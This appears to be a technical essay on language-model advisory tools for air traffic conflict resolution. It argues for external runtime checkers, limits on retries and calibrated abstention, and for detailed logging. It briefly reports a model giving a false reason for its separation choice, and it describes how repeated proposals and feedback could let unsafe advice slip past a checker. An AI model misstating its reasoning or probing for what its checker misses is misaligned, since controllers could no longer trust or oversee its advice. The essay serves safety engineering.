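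Advocates of language models therefore seldom claim that the models solve the geometry better. Xue's team explicitly does not aim to show that they outperform traditional methods. One argument is that controllers could state their preferences in ordinary words, such as leaving a heavy aircraft at its level or avoiding turns towards a neighbouring sector for the next half-hour. Someone would have to reprogram a solver with a fixed definition of the best solution to add such preferences. Andriuškevičius and Sun's agent accepts requests for heading changes, level changes or both, but they did not measure how often it complied, and GPT-4o strongly favoured level changes.

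Taking controllers' preferences into account doesn't necessarily require a language model. In the European JARVIS project, a program called CORA ranks a conventional tool's proposals by controllers' preferences, according to ENAC, the French civil aviation university that hosted the trial. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* describes how eight en-route controllers worked simulated traffic with no resolution advice, with advice learned from real controllers' decisions, and with advice based on expert judgement. The project had not released results at the time. Learned rankings suit habits that show up in past decisions. A language model has a clearer advantage when a controller voices a preference that applies only that afternoon. It could act on that preference while only choosing among a solver's answers.

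A second argument for using a language model is that it might cope better with unusual situations, such as a radio failure or a refused clearance, because it was trained on far more material about aviation than any rule program contains. This is plausible, but none of the three studies tested it. A wrong answer is also hardest to recognise in unusual situations.

The third argument, made by Andriuškevičius, is that an agent that gives its reasons in words would be easier to trust. In TAPAS, an earlier European project, controllers had to interpret a reinforcement-learning system's proposals from graphics, and they had particular trouble when it resolved several conflicts at once. But the Llama planner gave a false reason for its 500 ft of separation, so a written explanation helps only if a person or a program checks it against the numbers.

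Present evidence favors using conventional software for the geometry and a language model, if at all, for handling the controller's stated wishes. A trial with current models could change this conclusion, but it would have to compare them with a good solver.

### When a resolution causes the next conflict

Andriuškevičius and Sun often saw agents fail to predict the new conflicts their commands would cause. In one run with four aircraft, the planner commanded two of them to climb to the same altitude, 36,200 ft.

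Suppose the crossing example has a third aircraft, C, flying north 7 NM west of B, at the same level and speed as B. C stays 7 NM from B and passes 9.2 NM from A, so a conflict detector lists only A and B.

The left turn onto heading 350 still keeps B 9.5 NM from A, but B now moves west at 1.4 NM a minute, towards C. B and C lose separation after 1.4 minutes and pass 0.6 NM apart after five. The original conflict was 5.1 minutes away and would have brought A and B no closer than 4.2 NM, so the turn has replaced it with an earlier and more dangerous one.

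An agent that issues the command and then checks the traffic again would discover this only after B had started turning. In a simulator, the agent could correct the problem with a second command, but a controller on the radio would need another call and readback, with less than 90 seconds left. A support tool should therefore simulate the manoeuvre with all nearby traffic before it shows the advice.

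Timing matters in the same way. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026), a study of resolution advice on recorded aircraft tracks, reports that 93.5 per cent of its advisories came at least 35 seconds before the predicted conflict. The figure was 100 per cent for speed advice but 84.5 per cent for altitude advice. If a call, a readback and the start of a turn take half a minute, advice that arrives 35 seconds before the conflict leaves five seconds for the controller to consider it and for the aircraft to move clear.

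### A requirement for resolutions

Each resolution the tool proposes must keep every affected aircraft separated from all other traffic for at least ten minutes, including during the manoeuvre and the return to route. Checks of this separation must assume that the aircraft takes half a minute to respond and then climbs, descends or turns at the slowest rate normal for its type. The advice must name the aircraft and give the exact new heading, level or speed. Over a set of test cases, the tool's resolutions should cause no more losses of separation, add no more distance and require no more clearances than those of a conventional solver given the same traffic.

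An evaluator can start with the crossing example, where the left turn is acceptable, and then add C, after which the tool must no longer propose that turn. A fourth aircraft at flight level 360 can also block the climb. Turning A ten degrees left is still safe, leaving 9.5 NM to B and 14 NM to C. The evaluator should repeat each case with different random seeds, keep test cases out of any experience library, and compare the tool with a program that picks manoeuvres at random. The tool fails if it proposes a single manoeuvre that creates a new conflict.

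ICAO bans controllers from giving clearances that would break the separation minimum. Extending that ban to software that only advises is an inference, and so are the ten minutes and the half-minute delay. Andriuškevičius and Sun's failed runs support testing for new conflicts, and the NASA results support comparing every language model with a conventional method.

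## Keeping the safety check outside the language model

A developer could tell the language model to check its own proposals against these conditions, but models do this unreliably. The Llama verifier, for example, missed a listed conflict. A second model used as the checker may miss the same errors as the first, especially if the two had similar training.

Alternatively, the model can propose or select a resolution while separate, predictable software decides whether the controller sees it. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe such a system from their company, MSBAI. Learned models propose and rank actions, a rules engine can veto them, and a validated physical model or algorithm makes the final decision. No other advantage can offset a veto, so a turn that saves fuel but leaves 4.9 NM of separation where 5 NM is required is still rejected.

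The company's abstract claims that aviation, nuclear and national-security guidance "now requires this pattern". But the paper itself says that its sources include research papers, a proposed rule and an unfinished standard, and that they do not form a single certification regime.

### From proposal to display

The software first converts the proposal into a fixed record with a callsign, an action, a value and a unit. It rejects text that can be read in more than one way, such as "climb or turn left". It then confirms that exactly one aircraft in the live state has that callsign and that the value is valid, which rejects proposals with invented flights or impossible headings such as 370.

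Next, the software projects the path of every aircraft in and near the sector, including the proposed change. In the crossing example, it assumes B keeps flying straight for half a minute, to allow for the radio call and the pilot's response. The rule-based agent Mallard, from *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, also allows for wind, pilot delay and lost communications.

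The software then tests every pair of aircraft against the separation minima. With 30 aircraft in the sector, a turn by B affects 29 of the 435 pairs. Testing all 435 takes very little computing time and also catches changes elsewhere in the traffic.

Predicted positions are never exact, so the test needs a margin, as *Plan-and-Avoid* explains for its own separation test. Suppose that at time t the true positions of A and B lie within e_A(t) and e_B(t) of the predicted ones. The true distance can then fall short of the predicted distance d(t) by at most the sum of the two errors. Where the minimum is 5 NM, a pair at the same level passes only if, at every moment,

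d(t) ≥ 5 NM + e_A(t) + e_B(t)

For illustration, suppose each aircraft's position is wrong by up to 0.1 NM at the start and its velocity by up to 6 kt, or 0.1 NM a minute. The margin is then 0.2 NM plus 0.2 NM for every minute of prediction. The table shows the result for several proposals made at the start of the crossing, assuming each change of heading or speed happens instantly after the half-minute delay.

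| Proposal for B | Predicted closest distance | Distance required then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, heading 350 | 9.0 NM | 6.2 NM | pass |
| right, heading 010 | 0.6 NM | 6.4 NM | reject |
| slow down by 20 kt | 5.4 NM | 6.3 NM | reject |
| right, heading 035 | 12.5 NM | 6.8 NM | pass |

Slowing down would meet the minimum but not the minimum plus the margin. A larger margin makes the check safer but also makes it reject more resolutions that would have worked.

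The remaining tests cover airspace and aircraft limits. For the left turn, the software must confirm that the airspace to the west is open and that using it needs no agreement with a neighbouring sector. For a climb, it must confirm that B can reach flight level 360 at its current weight.

If the proposal passes every test, the software should write the advice on the screen directly from the checked record, because a language model rephrasing it afterwards could change the heading.

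### Lessons from flight control

Aerospace engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a common form, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, which engineers may not have fully verified, normally runs the system. If a monitor detects that the system is about to breach a safety limit, a switch hands control to a backup controller.

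*Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, says engineers can trust a monitor only if it is properly isolated and its check is enough to ensure safety. It also describes a "recovery region", the set of states from which the backup can always keep the system safe. The crossing example has a similar limit. A ten-degree left turn keeps A and B 5 NM apart only if B starts it within about 4.6 minutes, so the controller must make the call by 4.1 minutes. If the tool is still rejecting bad advice after that, the controller can no longer use this turn.

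When the monitor in a Simplex architecture rejects a command, a backup control system takes over. An advisory tool has no such automatic backup, so if a checker rejects its advice, the two aircraft are still in conflict. The tool therefore needs to have a resolution ready from a conventional solver, or it must tell the air traffic controller that it has none. A veto would also have had limited value in the drone experiment in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, because the model could only choose to speed up, hold or slow down, and in some situations all three may be unsafe.

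Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that engineers do not have to prove the backup controller safe in advance if software checks its behaviour at runtime. In one case study, neural network controllers prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands.

The method doesn't use any information about how either controller works internally. Similarly, a developer could replace the language model in an advisory tool without redoing the safety argument for the checker, but would need to test whether the new model's advice is useful. The F-16 result does not apply directly, because those controllers commanded the aircraft themselves, whereas a pilot who receives an instruction from air traffic control can respond late or refuse.

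A small checker is also easier to verify than a language model. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) applies a verification tool to a monitor that detects when an unmanned aircraft comes too close to other traffic. This kind of verification can show that the code matches its specification, but engineers still have to choose the right distances and assumptions.

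### Choosing from a solver's list

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built a prototype in which the language model does not devise manoeuvres. *Leveraging Large Language Models as an Interface to Conflict Resolution* (Berro, Deligiannaki and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea of having one controller, instead of two, run a sector. Conflict resolution emerged from workshops with controllers as a task that software could support.

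The prototype is called ALI, short for Air-traffic-control Language Interface. It combines a conflict resolution tool with a language model to find the solution closest to the controller's instructions, according to Berro, Stefani and Christensen (2026), in *ALI, the Air-traffic-control Language Interface (Version 1.0.0)*. The project's documentation, DLR-KI's *ALI, the Air-traffic-control Language Interface*, lists five steps:

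1. Detect the conflict.
2. Generate a list of possible solutions.
3. Remove those that break the filtering rules.
4. Sort the rest by the sorting rules.
5. Schedule the commands from the best solution.

The rules form a policy in ordinary language. The demonstration loads this policy with a BlueSky scenario of two aircraft on a collision course, so the controller does not have to speak the rules aloud.

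In the crossing example, the solver might offer a climb for B, a left turn for B and a left turn for A. Suppose the policy rules out level changes for heavy aircraft and prefers to keep traffic away from the western sector. If B is heavy, the filter removes the climb, and the sorting step puts A's turn first because B's turn would take it towards the western sector.

Berro's team tested the filtering and sorting on a synthetic dataset of policies and solutions, using several minimal scenarios. The paper's abstract reports success "in most cases" and a correct understanding of the task, but gives no percentage. It adds that the failures revealed several limitations of language models. The result shows that the method can work on simple examples, but not how often the model would choose what a controller wanted in a busy sector.

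DLR-KI tested the released software with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. The documentation warns that tests for repeatable answers may fail with some server setups, so the software could make a different choice on another run, even with the same policy and solutions.

A wrong choice by the model does less harm here than in a system where the model generates the manoeuvre. If every solution on the list is safe, the worst result is a manoeuvre the controller doesn't want. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* likewise says that limiting the model to filtering or ranking preserves safety guarantees.

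That guarantee depends on the list being safe and current. ALI's documented steps include no separate check between sorting and scheduling. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but an operational tool should test the chosen solution again on current data. It should also keep safety rules out of the policy. If a military area is closed this afternoon, the closure belongs in the checker's airspace data, so that enforcing it doesn't depend on the language model.

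### What the check cannot catch

A pass means the manoeuvre will keep the aircraft separated during the look-ahead time, provided the data is correct, the prediction errors stay within the margin and the pilot complies in time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly describes runtime assurance as limiting a learned controller's authority to times when the supporting assumptions hold. The tool should therefore keep testing those assumptions. If B hasn't started to turn after half a minute, the pass is no longer valid.

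Wrong data can cause errors in both the model and the checker. If the controller hasn't entered A's clearance to flight level 360, both programs will accept a climb by B to the same level. Their agreement is no evidence that the climb is safe, because both used the same incomplete data.

The prediction model's error can also exceed the margin. Suppose B starts its climb 3.5 minutes into the encounter and the software assumes a rate of 1,000 ft a minute. The check passes because B should reach its new level well before the aircraft come within 5 NM. If B is heavy and climbs at only 500 ft a minute, it will have gained 800 ft when they reach that distance, and they will lose separation.

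A safe manoeuvre may not be the one the controller asked for. If the controller wants B to turn and the model chooses A, the check still passes, because a left turn by A also resolves the conflict. Heading 035 in the table, which a model could produce by misordering the digits of 350, also passes. It sends B far off its route but keeps the aircraft well apart. Software can reject such errors only if the controller's request is also in a form the software can test, such as "turn B, by no more than 20 degrees".

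The check also does not help when the model misses the crossing and offers no advice, because there is no proposal to reject. Conflict detection must therefore run continuously on every pair of aircraft, without waiting for the language model.

### Is the language model still needed?

If software can reliably tell safe manoeuvres from unsafe ones, it can also find a resolution without a language model. It could try 30 changes of heading, level or speed for each of A and B, making 60 candidates. In a sector of 30 aircraft, each candidate must be tested against the 29 other aircraft, which makes 1,740 tests in all, little work for a computer. A simple solver would run these tests and pick the smallest safe change.

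This is a strong argument against using a language model to devise manoeuvres in ordinary conflicts. It is weaker against ALI, because the check may leave 20 safe candidates without identifying which one suits the controller's plan. A language model could choose among them based on an unusual request. But a menu with options such as "no level changes" could handle many common requests more predictably. A fair trial would compare the model and the menu on requests that the menu's designers had not foreseen.

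Language models could also help with tasks that don't involve choosing a manoeuvre. Ghazanfari and colleagues suggest using them to draft routine transmissions, support training simulators and screen recorded communications. Grosvenor and colleagues would use them to help people state their intent and review evidence, but not to automate safety decisions, though their company sells an alternative to systems built around language models.

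### Retrying until something passes

When the checker rejects a proposal, the system can ask the model for another. Unlimited retries would weaken the protection, because no checker is perfect and each retry is another chance for an unsafe proposal to pass.

Suppose every proposal from the model in a difficult conflict is unsafe, and the checker wrongly passes one unsafe proposal in 100. If the model gets one attempt, the controller has a 1 per cent chance of seeing unsafe advice. With three attempts the chance is about 3 per cent, and with 100 it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. This calculation assumes the checker's errors are independent. A predictable checker gives the same answer to the same proposal, so repeating a proposal adds no risk, but varied proposals are more likely to include one that its rules miss.

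Feedback can make this worse. If the software reports that 6.1 NM was slightly too little, the model's next proposal may leave 6.3 NM, just enough to pass. The model then tends to produce manoeuvres at the edge of the margin, where a small error in the prediction matters most.

A tool should therefore allow only a few attempts, record them all, and then pass the problem to the solver or the controller. Mallard also limits its search and alerts the controller if it finds no answer. The recommendation to limit retries comes from the arithmetic, not from an experiment with language models.

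### Independent safety nets

The safety nets protect against errors that both the adviser and its checker miss. Suppose the adviser and checker let through one dangerous error in 1,000 conflicts, and the safety net misses one dangerous situation in 100. If the failures are independent, a dangerous error gets past the net as well in one conflict in 100,000. If half of those errors come from a fault that also disables the net, this happens in about one conflict in 2,000, or 50 times as often.

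Shared software can cause such a fault. If the checker and the short-term conflict alert use the same code to convert kilometres to nautical miles, one mistake in that code affects both. Grosvenor and colleagues cite experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern of this kind is a fault shared by identical copies of software, and the established defence is to design the systems differently.

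Data paths can't always be completely separate. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes that short-term conflict alert works from surveillance data, which the adviser also needs. The alert should take its tracks straight from the surveillance system, before any software has filtered them or turned them into text for the model. TCAS is more independent because it interrogates nearby transponders itself. But if an aircraft transmits the wrong altitude, the adviser, the alert and TCAS can all be wrong.

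A safety net may send warnings to the advisory tool, but the tool must have no way to silence or adjust the net. When a pilot reports a TCAS command, the tool should stop advising on that aircraft's flight path, because contradictory instructions can be fatal, as they were over Überlingen in 2002.

### A requirement for the check

Separate software that contains no language model must approve every resolution before the controller sees it. This software must test the exact callsign and values that will appear on the screen, using current data. If it stops or fails, the tool must show no resolution. The model may make at most three proposals for each conflict. The safety nets must share no software with the adviser or its checker, and their data must not pass through either.

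An evaluator can replace the language model with a program that deliberately produces bad proposals: unknown callsigns, heading 370, the right turn onto heading 010, and a climb into an occupied level. The tool fails if it displays any proposal that proves unsafe in a second, independently written simulation. The evaluator should then stop the checker during a conflict and confirm that no new resolution appears. Finally, the evaluator replays the same traffic with the adviser working, switched off, and overloaded. The safety nets must give the same alerts at the same times in all three runs.

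The runtime assurance literature supports an isolated check, though its evidence comes from automatic control systems, not from systems that advise people. The limit of three proposals and the independence of the safety nets from the adviser are inferences. ICAO's rule that controllers must not rely on airborne collision avoidance when they separate aircraft gives some support to that independence, but it does not cover the design of advisory software.

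## Acting conservatively when uncertain

The separation check in the crossing example added a fixed margin for prediction errors, but real errors vary with the wind, the aircraft and the quality of the data. An advisory tool can mispredict where the aircraft will be, receive bad data, or get a wrong answer from its language model. Each kind of error needs its own estimate, because reducing one doesn't remove the others. A better wind forecast, for example, doesn't correct a false track or stop the model from swapping two digits of a heading.

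### Where the aircraft will be

Wind causes most of the error in predicted positions. An airliner in cruise usually holds its airspeed, so an unexpected headwind slows it over the ground and it reaches the crossing late. Paielli and Erzberger (1996), in *Conflict Probability Estimation for Free Flight*, give typical figures for aircraft with a flight management system. The error along the track grows by about 0.25 NM a minute, while the error to either side stays roughly constant at about 0.5 to 1 NM. These are root-mean-square values, which normally distributed errors exceed about one time in three. The separation check above allowed only 0.1 NM a minute for illustration, so an operational tool would need a larger margin.

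To get a probability, Paielli and Erzberger assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. They combine both aircraft's errors into one error in relative position and calculate how much of the distribution falls within the separation minimum. For two aircraft flying straight at the same level, with a predicted miss distance d, a standard deviation σ for its error, and a minimum of 5 NM, the result is

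P = Φ((5 − d)/σ) − Φ((−5 − d)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. The second term removes the cases in which the aircraft pass more than 5 NM apart on the opposite side, and it is practically zero here.

Suppose the predicted miss distance is 6 NM. If σ is 1.5 NM, the first term is Φ(−0.67), so the aircraft have a 25 per cent chance of passing within 5 NM of each other. If σ is 0.5 NM, the term is Φ(−2) and the chance is about 2 per cent. A controller whose display shows only "6 NM" can't tell these two cases apart.

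The larger error is realistic for the crossing example. Over 5.4 minutes the along-track error grows to about 1.35 NM, which gives a total error of 1.5 NM when combined with a sideways error of 0.7 NM. With a predicted distance of 4.2 NM, A and B then have a 69 per cent chance of losing separation if nobody acts.

Large errors in trajectory prediction are more common than a normal distribution would predict. Pereboom (2019), in *A Data-Driven comparison of Trajectory Prediction methodologies using ADS-B data*, projected recorded flights forward in a straight line and compared the results with their actual paths. The errors did not follow a normal distribution at any look-ahead time. After 5 minutes and 20 seconds, one error in ten was larger than the protected zone around an aircraft. Below 30,000 ft, where controllers turn aircraft more often, average errors were up to three times as large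 as above it.

These extremes matter most when a pair looks safe. If the predicted distance is 8 NM and σ is 0.5 NM, the formula gives a chance of about one in a billion. But if one flight in 20 turns unexpectedly, and the error for those flights has a σ of 5 NM, the chance is more than 1 per cent.

Another approach is to generate many possible futures. *FlowATC* (2026) draws 20 continuations of a flight and smooths their end points into a probability map. The map is narrow on straight en-route segments and widens before an approach turn because the time of the turn is uncertain. Twenty samples are too few to capture rare events reliably. If a pair of aircraft has a 2 per cent chance of losing separation, 20 independent samples of their joint future would contain no loss about two times in three.

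### Whether the data is right

When radar and satellite positions disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Averaging them can make things worse. If radar gives a miss distance of 4.2 NM and a spoofed satellite position gives 5.2 NM, the average of 4.7 NM matches neither. The tool should run the check separately with each position and tell the controller that the positions differ.

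Agreement between two sources is weak evidence if they share a fault, and badly matched sources can trigger alerts for conflicts that don't exist. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined 315 short-term conflict alerts from a live system in West African upper airspace. In 229 cases, the system had compared an aircraft with its own duplicate track because the radar and satellite positions did not line up. Another 29 alerts involved no aircraft.

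### Whether the model's answer is right

Engineers can ask a language model the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree, but agreement is only a rough guide to correctness. Low agreement can be harmless, as when answers to the crossing example are split between the climb and the left turn. It is more dangerous when a model repeats a wrong answer, like the "Roger" that Ghazanfari's team saw recur through a conversation.

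A model can also state its confidence as a number. That number is calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right. Only a comparison with known outcomes can establish this, and those outcomes should come from the same kind of traffic the model will be used for.

Conformal prediction turns such a comparison into a threshold without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), the user picks an acceptable miss rate ε and sorts N past scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at rank (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number.

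For example, a developer could score 99 past encounters by how far the predicted miss distance exceeded the actual one. For a miss rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 2.1 NM, the tool adds it to the 5 NM separation minimum and warns about any pair of aircraft with a predicted miss distance below 7.1 NM. The chance that the next prediction is too high by more than 2.1 NM is then at most 5 per cent. The developer could use the same method to set the confidence below which a language model must abstain.

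The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. A new route structure or an updated language model can break this condition. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) mentions variants designed to tolerate such shifts. The guarantee also limits only the average miss rate across all cases, so most of the misses could involve climbing aircraft. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most one in 1,000 requires at least 999 past encounters.

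*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists 31 papers on abstention, deferral and oversight, but the results so far give little reason to trust a language model's own judgment about when to abstain. *EARS* (2026) reports that in AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark covering many kinds of unanswerable question, even strong reasoning models often answered when they should have declined. In another benchmark, ConfuseBench, models had trouble identifying the cause of their uncertainty.

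These benchmarks test general questions. No study appears to have measured calibration on traffic conflicts, although a small one may exist. The BlueSky studies of conflict resolution count successes and failures, which doesn't show whether a model was less confident when it was wrong. The dangerous downgrade rate from Chang's team comes closer to measuring this, but for readbacks rather than conflicts. Li and colleagues also report that few aviation systems combine uncertainty estimates with traceable evidence.

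### When to intervene

Let p be the probability that two aircraft will lose separation, C the cost of a manoeuvre and L the cost of a loss of separation. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pL. A manoeuvre that is certain to work costs C. Intervening is therefore cheaper when C < pL, or

p > C/L

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) derives the same rule for weather warnings. If a manoeuvre leaves a probability r of losing separation from any aircraft, the expected loss from acting is C + rL, and the rule becomes p − r > C/L. When the third aircraft is west of B, the left turn onto heading 350 makes r almost 1, so no value of p would justify the turn.

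The table applies the simple rule to predictions with a normal error of 1.5 NM, assuming all miss distances are equally common. An alert is needless if the pair would have stayed at least 5 NM apart without it.

| Cost of a loss of separation, in manoeuvres | Alert if the probability exceeds | Alert if the predicted distance is below | Conflicts missed | Needless alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 5.0 NM | 12% | 12% |
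| 6 | 16% | 6.5 NM | 2.5% | 25% |
| 44 | 2.3% | 8.0 NM | 0.3% | 38% |
| 740 | 0.13% | 9.5 NM | 0.01% | 47% |

A cautious tool will raise many needless alerts even if its probabilities are exactly right, so a high false alert rate alone does not prove that the tool is bad.

People have good reasons to disagree about how to weigh the harms. Two aircraft that cross 4.2 NM apart usually harm nobody, while a head-on encounter at the same level could kill hundreds, yet both count as losses of separation. The airline pays for the extra fuel, the controller has more to attend to, and the passengers bear the risk. Some would also refuse to trade the separation minimum against other goals, since ICAO makes it an obligation. But a tool that allowed no risk would turn aircraft constantly. Paielli and Erzberger point out that nobody can reduce the probability of conflict to zero without gross inefficiency.

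The designers of ACAS X faced the same question for collision avoidance. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of adjustment over fifteen months. The first three versions issued fewer alerts than TCAS but more disruptive commands to climb or descend. The engineers then raised the penalty for alerts and added one for large changes in vertical speed. They chose the penalties partly by looking at the resulting behaviour, and an air traffic provider would probably have to do the same.

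The table suggests that the exact weight given to a loss of separation matters less than one might expect. Treating a loss as equivalent to 740 manoeuvres instead of 44 raises the needless share only from 38 to 47 per cent. The needless share would be higher with the more extreme errors that Pereboom found.

### How controllers respond to false alerts

The simple rule assumes that people act on every warning. Roulston and Smith also consider users who respond less often as false alarms increase. In their simplest model of such users, the best probability threshold for issuing a warning rises to about 58 per cent, even when a manoeuvre is a tiny burden compared with the loss it is meant to prevent. In air traffic, a system using that threshold would not warn controllers about pairs of aircraft with an even chance of conflict. Whether that is sensible depends on how controllers respond to false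 alarms.

False alerts are common in live operations. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts in American en-route centres and 44 per cent in terminal facilities were unnecessary.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested for a cry-wolf effect. They used radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities to check whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, and how long the response took. Forty-seven per cent of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more ignored or delayed responses to true ones, nor more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

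The West African system had a far worse record. Diack and colleagues judged 313 of its 315 alerts (99.4 per cent) false. Of the 26 controllers they surveyed, 73 per cent said that false alerts increased their workload, and 27 per cent said they suppressed the alerts. No incident followed during the eleven-month study, perhaps because other tools warned controllers earlier.

The kind of false alert may explain part of the difference. A controller who checks two real aircraft passing 6 NM apart has lost little. An alert about an aircraft and its own duplicate track gives no useful information, and controllers soon recognise the pattern. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect…* (2007) distinguishes compliance (acting when an alert sounds) from reliance (trusting that all is well when it is silent). False alerts reduce compliance, whereas missed alerts reduce reliance.

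All this evidence concerns conventional alerts that give no instructions. Needless advice could be more disruptive than a needless alert, because a controller who accepts it makes a radio call and turns an aircraft that was never in danger.

### Why silence is not a safe default

While a language model abstains, aircraft A and B keep converging, and the controller has only 4.1 minutes in which to call B's left turn. An empty advice window could mean that there is no conflict, that the tool has abstained, or that it has crashed. A controller who assumes there is no conflict may lose several of those minutes.

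Acting on every doubt is also unsafe, because even carefully tuned advice can cause near-collisions. In simulated encounters, Holland and colleagues counted the near mid-air collisions that occurred only because of a collision avoidance system's advice. With TCAS, these came to 1.62 per cent of the number expected without any system, and with ACAS X, 0.81 per cent. Both systems prevented far more near-collisions than they caused.

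The rule p > C/L compares acting now with never acting, so it leaves out waiting, which is often reasonable. Paielli and Erzberger describe the trade-off, in which an early manoeuvre adds less distance but may prove unnecessary, while a later one rests on better information but has to be sharper. In a crossing like the example, waiting two minutes reduces σ from 1.5 to 1.1 NM. If the predicted separation is still 6 NM, the chance of a loss of separation falls from 25 to 18 per cent. Over the same two minutes, the separation that the left turn would achieve shrinks from 9.5 to 7.6 NM. A tool can wait as long as a good resolution will still be available afterwards.

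### Responses between advice and silence

When positions are uncertain, the tool can widen its margin and keep advising. If old wind data raises σ from 1.5 to 2 NM, a tool with a threshold of 2.3 per cent should alert below 9 NM instead of 8. The left turn, at 9.5 NM, is still acceptable.

If one missing fact would settle the matter, it is better for the tool to ask the controller for it, for example, "Is A cleared to flight level 360?" Given how models performed in ConfuseBench, ordinary software rather than the language model should choose the question, based on which fields are missing or contradictory. Until the controller replies, the tool should treat the clearance as unconfirmed.

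If neither remedy is enough, the tool should show that it is giving no advice, along with the two aircraft, the time left and the reason, for example "A and B, call within 2 minutes, no advice: positions disagree". The conflict must stay on the display.

The declaration has to come early enough for the controller to use it. If a controller needs two minutes to study the pair, choose a resolution and check it against other traffic, the tool in the crossing example must hand over within the first 2.1 minutes of the encounter, even if another minute of computation might produce an answer. If a conflict first appears after its handover deadline, perhaps because a pilot turns without warning, the tool should hand over immediately.

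### A requirement for uncertainty

For every conflict, the tool must show advice or declare that it has none at least two minutes before the last moment a controller's call could prevent the loss of separation. If the conflict becomes detectable only after that point, the tool must alert the controller at once. It may miss these deadlines in at most one conflict in 1,000. At most half of its alerts, including declarations that it has no advice, may concern pairs of aircraft that would have stayed separated without action. The display must distinguish "no conflict found", "no advice" and "not working". The tool must not use a language model's confidence to show or withhold advice unless tests on traffic conflicts have shown the confidence is calibrated.

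An evaluator can run the tool on 3,000 conflicts that its developers have never used. If it misses none, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate is below one in 1,000. The evaluator must measure the share of needless alerts on ordinary traffic in the sector, because a set of difficult encounters would distort it. Both figures are needed to catch a tool that always abstains, which produces too many needless alerts, and one that stays silent, which misses conflicts. The evaluator should report them separately for level and climbing aircraft, then repeat the tests with duplicate tracks, old wind data and missing clearances.

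Wickens and colleagues found no cry-wolf effect in live operations at an average false alert rate of 47 per cent, which gives some support to the limit of one half. Applying their result to advice is an inference, and the two-minute figure and the miss rate are also inferences. AbstentionBench supports the condition on the model's confidence, though its questions come from outside air traffic control.

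## Recording and explaining each piece of advice

Suppose a controller accepts the left turn for aircraft B, and B then loses separation from a third aircraft. Investigators may start work days later, and they need to know which data the tool had, which checks it ran and what appeared on the screen. The controller had four minutes left and needed a reason short enough to read and check before making the radio call. The tool therefore has to produce both a full log for investigators and a short reason for the controller.

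### Contents of the record

| Item | In the crossing example | What investigators can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input snapshot, with the time and source of each value | A and B level at 350, positions 4 seconds old | which data was available, and whether it was right |
| Model version, prompt, temperature, random seed | the exact release, not just the product name | which software produced the advice |
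| Tool calls and results | closest approach 4.2 NM in 5.4 minutes | whether the model received correct figures |
| Every proposal and its checks | heading 010 rejected, heading 350 passed | whether the checker worked |
| Text shown, with times | "B left heading 350" | what the controller could have read, and for how long |
| Controller's response | accepted, changed, rejected or none | whether the advice affected the traffic |

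The snapshot matters most when the data was wrong. For example, the tool advised a climb for B when the controller had not typed in A's clearance to flight level 360. The radar recording shows A climbing, so the advice looks absurd. The snapshot shows that A's cleared level was still 350 in the tool's data, and the voice recording contains the missing clearance. Together they show that the error was in the data feed rather than in the model.

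The record should also include proposals that the checker rejected. If the share of rejections rises from one in 50 to one in five after someone edits the prompt, the provider gets a warning before bad advice reaches a controller. Storage is not an obstacle, because a centre that produced 5,000 pieces of advice a day, at 100 kilobytes each, would fill 15 gigabytes in 30 days.

### Existing recording duties

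Air traffic service providers already record controllers' voices and surveillance data. The FAA's *Section 4. Recorders* ranks radar controllers first and traffic managers seventh in the order for assigning voice recording channels at American en-route centres. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority's *CAP 670* (2019) sets separate requirements for recording, keeping and replaying surveillance data. But that data may not show what the controller saw. Screen recordings do, according to *Recordings of ATS Operations*, so they are the better check on a tool's log of what it displayed.

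Retention periods for recordings vary. Spain's provider, ENAIRE, stores operational voice recordings for 45 days, or longer if someone may be liable, according to its *Operational recordings*. *Air Traffic Service Equipment*, part of an older British order, set a 30-day retention period for records of messages and signals.

The rules for recording conversation at controllers' desks are weaker. After the Überlingen collision, German investigators asked ICAO to require microphones at controllers' workstations. According to a paper on EASA's website, controllers sitting close together sometimes coordinate without using the recorded lines. In 2006 ICAO recommended this kind of recording but did not require it. European rules require these recordings to be kept for 24 hours of operation, and ICAO's *Safety Recommendation* (2022) contains a Dutch proposal to extend this to 30 days. Twenty-four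 hours would also be too short for records of a model's advice, because a pilot's report or a pattern of odd proposals may surface a week later.

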